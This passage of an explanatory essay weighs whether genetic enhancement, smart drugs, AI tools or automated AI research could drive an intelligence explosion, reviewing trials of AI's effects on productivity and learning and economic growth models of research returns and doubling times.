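Nucleus tested its models on about 40,000 adult siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Testing on siblings matters because some early scores partly reflected how well off a family was, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, and that doesn't help anyone choose between embryos with the same parents. But nobody has followed children who were selected as embryos by an intelligence score to find out how intelligent they become. *Foretelling the Future*,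 a 2025 review, says that screening for traits that depend on many genes is still experimental and that most of the data come from models.

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had advised in December 2025 that such screening was not ready for use in clinics.

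Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* goes further and compares Nucleus to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, partly because no major genetic markers for intelligence exist. It is right about the markers, but many weak ones can together give a useful prediction. A better criticism is that customers may expect far more than the average gain of a few IQ points. Some parents pay up to $50,000 for services that promise to screen for IQ, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in UC Davis's magazine.

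Laws on embryo screening vary widely. Britain allows it only to prevent serious inherited disease, and some countries have no specific rules (Progress Educational Trust, *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*, 2019). According to a 2026 article in Live Science, there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before companies sell it, and little requires them to disclose the studies behind their products.

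### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Much larger gains would require many rounds of selection. Shulman suggested in 2009 that scientists might carry them out without waiting for any children to grow up, as EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* recounts. The method has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
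3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough.

If each round added the 11.5 IQ points that Shulman and Bostrom estimated for selecting the best of ten embryos, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. The real gain would be smaller, because each round reduces the genetic variation available to the next. The predictions might also fail, because researchers build the scores from data on people alive today, and nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in someone with a combination of genes that has never existed.

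Scientists can't yet carry out the second step in humans. The EA Forum entry cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from eggs or sperm made this way will be born around 2036. A single birth would still be far from ten reliable rounds. The method also needs many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which might put parents off. In surveys, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

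### Editing many genes at once

Gene editing could in principle add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. The case showed that edited embryos can become living children, but not that the method is safe or that it can raise intelligence.

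Raising intelligence through gene editing would require changing a great many genes. If the average edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits in the same embryo. Making many edits at once is called multiplex editing, and each additional cut adds to the risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* concluded, based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, that editing could not make more than a few different changes at a time.

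Gene editing also requires more knowledge than embryo selection, because editors need to know which variants affect intelligence, not just which ones predict it. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant with no effect on intelligence can still predict it by sitting next to one that does have an effect. Selecting embryos with the first variant works because they usually carry the second as well, but editing in only the first would not change intelligence.

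Companies currently present embryo editing as a way to prevent disease. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is using cells to test its technology for repairing defective genes and hopes to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and has renewed the ban in later budgets. British law also forbids such pregnancies.

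### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface lets a person exchange information directly with a machine by recording signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Adults could use an implant, so there would be no need to wait for a child to grow up. People sometimes imagine an implant that provides perfect memory or instant arithmetic.

*SRG 4* summarises several reasons Bostrom gave to be sceptical of brain implants. Brain surgery is risky, and the eyes already take in information so quickly that it would be hard for an implant to do better. The brain would still have to make sense of the information, and that may be the real bottleneck. People also could not simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

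Brain implants have so far been medical treatments, not cognitive enhancements. They have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and allowed paralysed people to communicate and to move robot arms. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that a woman who had lost the ability to speak clearly could produce 62 words a minute through implants in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. A healthy person could use an implant to consult an AI system without typing, but most of the benefit would come from the AI, which is also available on a phone.

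### Waiting for the children to grow up

Embryo selection has the best evidence of these methods, but it is slow. An embryo takes nine months to become a baby, and the baby usually takes 25 years or more to become a researcher. Repeated selection in a laboratory would speed up breeding, but the children would still take as long to grow up. This generation time, the time between producing a more capable mind and putting the next improvement to use, strongly affects how fast any feedback loop can run.

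Some people hope that enhanced humans could help make superintelligent AI safe, but the wait for those humans to grow up is a serious drawback. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion suggested creating people clever enough to solve such problems, "assuming we last long enough for them to mature".

A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and would probably finish a doctorate in the 2050s. Scientists could learn something earlier by giving such children intelligence tests at school, but they would have to wait to see what the children could do as adults. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the first baby whose parents had used a polygenic score was born in mid-2020 and is now six.

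## Does AI software make its users more capable?

AI software reaches people much faster than a genetic change could, because they don't have to be born with it and grow up before it helps them. Someone can start using a chatbot today and switch to a better one when it comes out. Vinge called this use of computers intelligence amplification. Randomised trials have found cases where AI software improved people's work only while they were using it, cases where it taught them something they kept, and cases where it left them less able than if they had never had it.

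### Working with AI

Most early trials found that AI helped people get more done. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists several. Customer-support agents became 14 to 15% more productive on average, and the novices among them became 34% more productive. Software developers in field experiments produced about 26% more.

Experienced people may gain less. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%.

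This result is dated because the trial used models from early 2025, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR, the research organisation that ran it, started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

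The true gains were probably larger than measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. TFD's blog analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), fits this explanation. It found that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

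People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times what it would be without AI. One reason is that people use AI for extra jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building a dashboard for data that nobody urgently needs. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the programmers' estimates in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

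*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. It estimates that engineers who adopted coding agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, completed about 24% more pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the code) than they would have otherwise. The engineers chose whether to use the agents, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The number of pull requests also doesn't show how large or useful the changes were.

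More code also means more checking. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than those gains.

### Learning with AI

A tool can raise someone's output without teaching them anything. To find out what people have learned, researchers take the AI away and give everyone the same test.

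*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils. It took place in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm, but the gains pupils made with it during practice did not last once they worked without it.

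Some later trials found that using AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, in which nobody was allowed AI, that group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. Cheating on the test may explain about a fifth of the difference. A week later, when nobody cheated, the advantage was 0.21 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

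Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, about the same as methylphenidate's. But a lesson with AI adds knowledge of one subject, which students can retain and build on after a drug would have worn off. The effect doesn't show that the students reason better in general.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors. Its 2,383 students completed part of a practice GRE, an American entrance exam for postgraduate courses, before and after an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos. Students with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with human tutors improved by about as much as those with AI tutors. The cheapest AI tutor cost seven cents a session.

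Northcutt and colleagues connect this to the intelligence explosion. They suggest that people who learn from better teaching technology might use and develop it better, and so learn faster still. They call this "recursive human self-improvement" and give three conditions for it:

1. The technology improves people's abilities.
2. People with improved abilities are better at using the technology.
3. Better use leads to consistent further gains.

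The trial tested only the first condition, and only immediately after the lesson. The third condition is much harder to meet, because the hundredth hour of tutoring may add far less than the first. The people who build AI systems also know far more than a GRE tutor could teach them. But there is some evidence that experts can learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025), which reports a trial with 165 British pupils, found that several of the human tutors had learned new teaching methods from the AI.

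### Relying on AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

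The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 | 39% |
| Handed over more and more as they went on | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 31 | 24% |

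The 26 programmers chose their own ways of working, and they were spread over six patterns, so each average comes from only a few people. But the same result appears in Contractor and Reyes's trial. Students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept more of their gains.

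*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, people worked on 11 fraction problems, and some of the people could use a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these and the control group 77%. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

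In the experiment on reading comprehension, the AI group also gave up more often, skipping 8% of the final questions compared with 1% in the control group. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to instant answers, so working alone feels harder. However, participants were paid the same whether they tried or not, and they took the test straight after losing access to the AI. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

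These experiments mostly show people failing to learn rather than losing skills they already had. In the fractions experiment, the control group had just solved 11 problems by themselves, so they had more practice. The evidence that experienced workers lose skills is mostly observational. Liu and colleagues, for example, cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of how people use AI at work mainly show them using skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are acquiring those skills.

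Better models will not necessarily solve this problem. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4 and Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, both now well behind the best models. A programmer would probably save more time on the same tasks with a current model. But people learn less because they skip the work, and a better model makes skipping it easier. The effect still appeared with GPT-5. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, even though ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5.

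### An explosion of many minds

A group can become more capable even if none of its members does. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Science, March 2026) that intelligence has grown this way in the past. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humans, and reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it far surpasses everyone.

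Evans and colleagues describe several earlier intelligence explosions. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and law stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run. They think intelligence will grow in the same way, "like a city", as billions of people work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in constantly changing teams.

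Evans and colleagues base their evidence from AI on their earlier study of reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models' text often resembled a debate between people with different views, and encouraging this made the answers more accurate. But each debate took place inside one model. If intelligence comes from different perspectives challenging one another, a large group of AI agents might supply all of those perspectives without any people. Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", but do not test whether the humans would still improve the results.

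The contrast with Good is also smaller than it looks, because his argument works just as well if thousands of machines design the next generation together. An intelligence explosion of that social kind could still be too fast for people to follow.

### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of what happens to the human in a human-computer team as the computer improves. Vinge wanted tournaments to admit such teams, and within a few years some did. In June 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov, each using a computer, drew a match 3–3 in León, Spain, according to *The Rise and Fall*, a history of the idea.

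Eight "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to humans, programs and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first, even though the best programs were already stronger than any human. Kasparov, quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), concluded from the 2005 result that a weak player with a good method of working with a computer could beat both a strong computer and a stronger player with a worse method.

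The teams' moves were not clearly better than those of computers playing alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later chess program to compare freestyle games with games that computers played alone in the same years. Teams had 85 of the 100 performances that best matched the program's preferred moves, but when he ranked performances by the size of the mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. The humans may therefore have added less than the tournament victories suggest.

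Often the human only chose which program to trust when several disagreed, without adding any chess judgement of their own. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this choice with two programs, one trained to play like a strong amateur and one that had learned by playing against itself. Whenever they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their two moves.

When the partners were about equally strong, the team did much better than either alone. Against the same opponent, the more humanlike program scored 40%, its self-taught partner scored 35%, and the team scored 54% with the best practical manager. As the researchers made the self-taught partner stronger, this benefit shrank and then vanished. A manager that could simulate how the game would continue still found moves by the weaker partner that were worth choosing, but no practical manager could identify when to choose them.

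In real chess, programs became so strong that a human could no longer help by choosing between them, and another program now does the choosing, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). *AI in Chess* puts the gap between the best program and the best human at 820 Elo points, which means the human would score less than 1% against it. The same source dates the centaur era from 1998 to about 2014.

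The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but in other work, such as writing software or planning a building, someone has to decide what the result is for. People could keep that role long after AI has become better at the work. They would then be more like clients than colleagues, and their checking could slow the work down, as it already does for many programmers. Where results are easy to check automatically, human judgement could keep improving them for a much shorter time than it did in chess.

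## When does greater intelligence speed up its own growth?

The second step of the argument is that greater intelligence helps to produce still greater intelligence, so its growth speeds up. Few people would dispute that it helps, but engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Whether growth speeds up depends on how much each improvement helps people or machines find the next one, and how much harder the next one is to find.

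### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have long studied the second of these because it also affects how fast economies grow. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence. For about half a century, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

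In an earlier version of the paper, from 2017, Bloom and colleagues also looked at crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic productivity has grown no faster than before. At this rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. The likely reason is that researchers make the easier discoveries first, though there are other possible explanations, for example that companies may be doing more research that only protects their market position.

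### A model of the race

Most recent work on intelligence explosions uses a simple equation from this branch of economics:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is the amount of research labour. λ (lambda) describes the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

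The equation is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A. The left side is then the growth rate, the percentage by which technology improves each year:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Doubling the research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling the level of technology divides it by 2^β. A fixed number of researchers will therefore keep improving technology, but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep the percentage constant, the number of researchers has to keep growing.

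Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1 and calculated β from the data. In chip making, research productivity (the growth achieved per researcher) fell by about 7% a year while chips improved by 35% a year, so β is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3.4. The value for chips is lower because ideas got harder to find only slowly relative to the progress made. Sustaining Moore's law required many more researchers over time, but chips also improved enormously.

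The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. In the long run, doubling research labour raises technology to 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached. If λ is 1, r is 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy. Those figures include laboratories and equipment in research effort, so r for researchers alone would be lower.

### Researchers that can be copied

Better technology has sometimes increased the number of researchers. For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites a 1993 study by economist Michael Kremer, which found that growth had sped up over the last million years roughly in proportion to the population. But each round of this feedback loop took a human generation, and the loop weakened once richer families started having fewer children.

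AI could form a much tighter feedback loop, because an AI researcher is a program that a company can copy. The number of copies it can run depends on how many chips it has and how much computing each copy needs. If better software halves the computing needed, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce might be. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count that as a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers,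 though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

If AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently the software runs, then E is proportional to A. Writing E = kA, where k is a constant, turns the growth equation into:

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r above 1), the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller than β (r below 1), the growth rate falls as the software improves. If they are equal (r exactly 1), the software keeps improving by a constant percentage.

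Ord points out that this is a "labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Most people mean something else by an intelligence explosion, and the difference is important. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for AI that becomes more capable instead of cheaper to run, but only by making what they call a potentially questionable assumption, that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. Ord thinks the model may underestimate what could happen, because AI researchers could work on greater intelligence as well as greater efficiency.

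The equation also assumes that people are no longer needed for any part of the work. If people still did a tenth of it at the same speed as before, AI could make the whole process at most ten times faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) makes the speed-up depend on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit the overall pace.

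### From doubling to doubling

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The exponent λ − β is then 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

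The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long better software currently takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The later ones follow from it:

| Doubling | Length | Time since the start | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times as good |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times |
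| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times |

By the ninth doubling, after about 17 months, progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start, so progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

The example is very sensitive to the value of r. If λ were 1 and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take nearly 15 years. At today's pace, without any acceleration, they would take less than three and a half years. It would be odd if automating research slowed progress. The example gives this result because it leaves out the staff and computing power that companies add every year, on which today's pace depends. It also leaves out a possible jump in speed at the start, when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand human ones.

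### How well does anyone know r?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies that r is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill made the comparison for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two areas, so the data don't rule out values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

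Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort because it misses work in other fields, such as computer vision, whose ideas have improved language models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing 3.7-fold, while AI software became about three times as efficient each year. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, as they estimate, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this method omits academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. Including it would lower the growth in effort and so raise r.

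Other reasons also suggest that the published estimates are too high. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software advances only bring gains at large scale, so the estimates may attribute to software some of the progress that came from extra chips. Ho and Whitfill's rough allowance for a fixed supply of computing cuts each of their estimates of r to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. However, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

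The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when one would expect them to get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ or β separately. Only r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. In Chan and colleagues' example, keeping the same r but reducing λ to 1 would delay the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

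On the other hand, most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training. They leave out improvements from later training and from better tools for the AI, and including these would raise r. The estimates also count researchers without adjusting for how good they are. A huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, and if so, increasingly capable AI would add more to research than the equation predicts.

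A deeper problem is that economists developed the equation for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. Applied to a workforce that grows a hundredfold within months or years, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to try out one set of changes before planning the next.

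Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conclusion still holds. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower, or automation only raises growth to a faster but steady rate. An r above 1 would then not be enough for an explosion. Nobody has good data on how fast this technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

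Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the methods behind such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* and warn that poor data can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) still gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Two METR researchers (2026), who helped to write a longer study of the economics, are more cautious and say only that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Their caution seems fair, since the estimates lie on both sides of 1.

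### What a smart drug would do

The same model shows why a better drug would probably not start an explosion. Suppose a safe pill made every researcher 3% more productive. (This is not the same as adding three IQ points, whose effect on research nobody knows.) E would rise by 3%, once, and progress would speed up at first. But researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner, and the growth rate would fall back to what it would have been without the pill, leaving technology about 1.03^r times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

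For the American economy, with r at about 0.3, that is a permanent gain of 0.9%. Productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to 1.545% a year, and half of the increase would be gone after about 14 years. If the pill went to the people who develop AI software, with r at 1.4, the software would end up about 4% better, which is about eight days of improvement at the current pace.

Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, imagines a cheap and safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1%. Nobody who took it would notice much, but if all of the world's 10 million scientists took it, science would speed up by about as much as if there were 100,000 more of them. Bostrom writes that even Einstein or Darwin at their best could not have made such a difference.

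The arithmetic is right, but the number of scientists is growing anyway. American research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If the world's 10 million scientists increased at that rate, there would be 100,000 more in less than three months. In the growth model, Bostrom's pill would therefore put science about three months ahead and keep it there. That would still be a remarkable achievement for one drug, and it supports his main point, that society spends too little on such research. The pill might also be worth more than this, since extra scientists need salaries and laboratories, and it would help engineers and schoolchildren too.

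Bostrom describes the drug as a scientific advance that speeds up other scientific advances. To make a loop, each drug would have to speed up the search for the next, so in the model E would have to rise with A. Ho and Whitfill's version of the equation makes E proportional to A^c, where c measures how strongly E responds to A. For AI software that researchers can copy freely, c is 1. Progress accelerates if c × r is above 1, so with an r of 1.4, c would have to be above about 0.7. Each doubling in the quality of the drugs would then have to make pharmacologists at least 1.6 times as productive. At present c is close to zero for drugs, because better drugs hardly improve the thinking of the people who develop them.

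Drug research has also been getting harder. According to Bloom and colleagues, the number of new drugs per unit of research effort fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015. If each new smart pill took ten years to develop, it would have to make researchers over 40% more productive than the last one did, just to keep the flow of new drugs steady with the same number of researchers. That gain is far larger than anything the trials of existing smart pills suggest.

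### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the doublings in Chan and colleagues' example kept getting shorter in the same way, infinitely many of them would fit into the first 19 months. On a graph, the curve would get steeper and steeper as it approached, but never crossed, a vertical line called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes technology could become infinite. The asymptote is a sign that the model must stop working before then.

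Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, not for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.5, λ/β would be 2 and Ord's r would be 1.5.

Ord's main result concerns the generation time, which is how long each round of the loop takes. The equation leaves this out by treating progress as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord compares the loop to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps.

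If each round of improvement takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year. Each round brings a finite improvement, so ability stays finite and its growth curve never has a vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each generation squared the ability of the one before, a score of 10 would become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

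Growth reaches an asymptote only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. Ord's example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who in 1985 imagined AI doing the work of making computers faster. Each time computers doubled in speed, the AI would think twice as fast and so need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. If the generation time fell more slowly, from 12 months to 6, then 4, then 3 and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

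The size of each improvement hardly affects whether growth has an asymptote. If the rounds get shorter fast enough, even adding the same small amount each time leads to one, but otherwise no improvement is large enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per round could get arbitrarily close to zero, so he considers faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote the more likely kind of explosion.

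In one possible scenario he describes, human researchers at first improve AI by a steady percentage each year. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new, much higher percentage. Eventually the AI approaches some limit, perhaps the available chips or data, and progress levels off.

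An explosion without an asymptote could still be dangerous. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the growth rate never rose again, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

It would also be hard to recognise an explosion while it was happening. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it could continue in that pattern forever without reaching an asymptote, though many people would think one was approaching. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so two people could disagree about whether the same progress was accelerating. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation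 times, which can at least be measured in days.

### Genes, drugs and software

The biological and digital routes differ most in generation time. If each round made researchers 10% more productive, doubling their productivity would take about seven rounds. The table compares how long that would take by each route. For drugs, the generation time is how long it typically takes to develop and test a new medicine.

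| Route | What one round involves | Generation time | Time to double productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | A selected or edited embryo becomes a working researcher | About 26 years | About 190 years |
| Drugs | Researchers develop a new drug and test it in trials | About 10 years | About 70 years |
| AI software | A company designs and trains a new model | 3 months or more | About 2 years or more |

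Bloom and colleagues found that American research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. On these assumptions, genes and drugs would provide some of the extra effort, but most of it would still have to come from hiring more researchers.

Genetic methods might achieve far more than 10% in one round. Repeated embryo selection in a laboratory, if it ever works, could produce people well beyond today's range of intelligence, and nobody knows how much research they would do. With a fixed number of researchers, each generation would have to be four times as productive as its parents just to keep growth steady, because the productivity required doubles every 13 years and a generation lasts 26. Growth would speed up only if they exceeded that, and the next improvement would still be a generation away.

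AI can improve through feedback loops of very different lengths. Ord's examples range from decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, to seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around its underlying model but not the model itself. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. Training a new model changes much more, but Chan and colleagues note that it can take three months or longer. In their example, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. To match that pace, companies would have to get several doublings out of a single new model, make training much faster, or keep improving a model after training.

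## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

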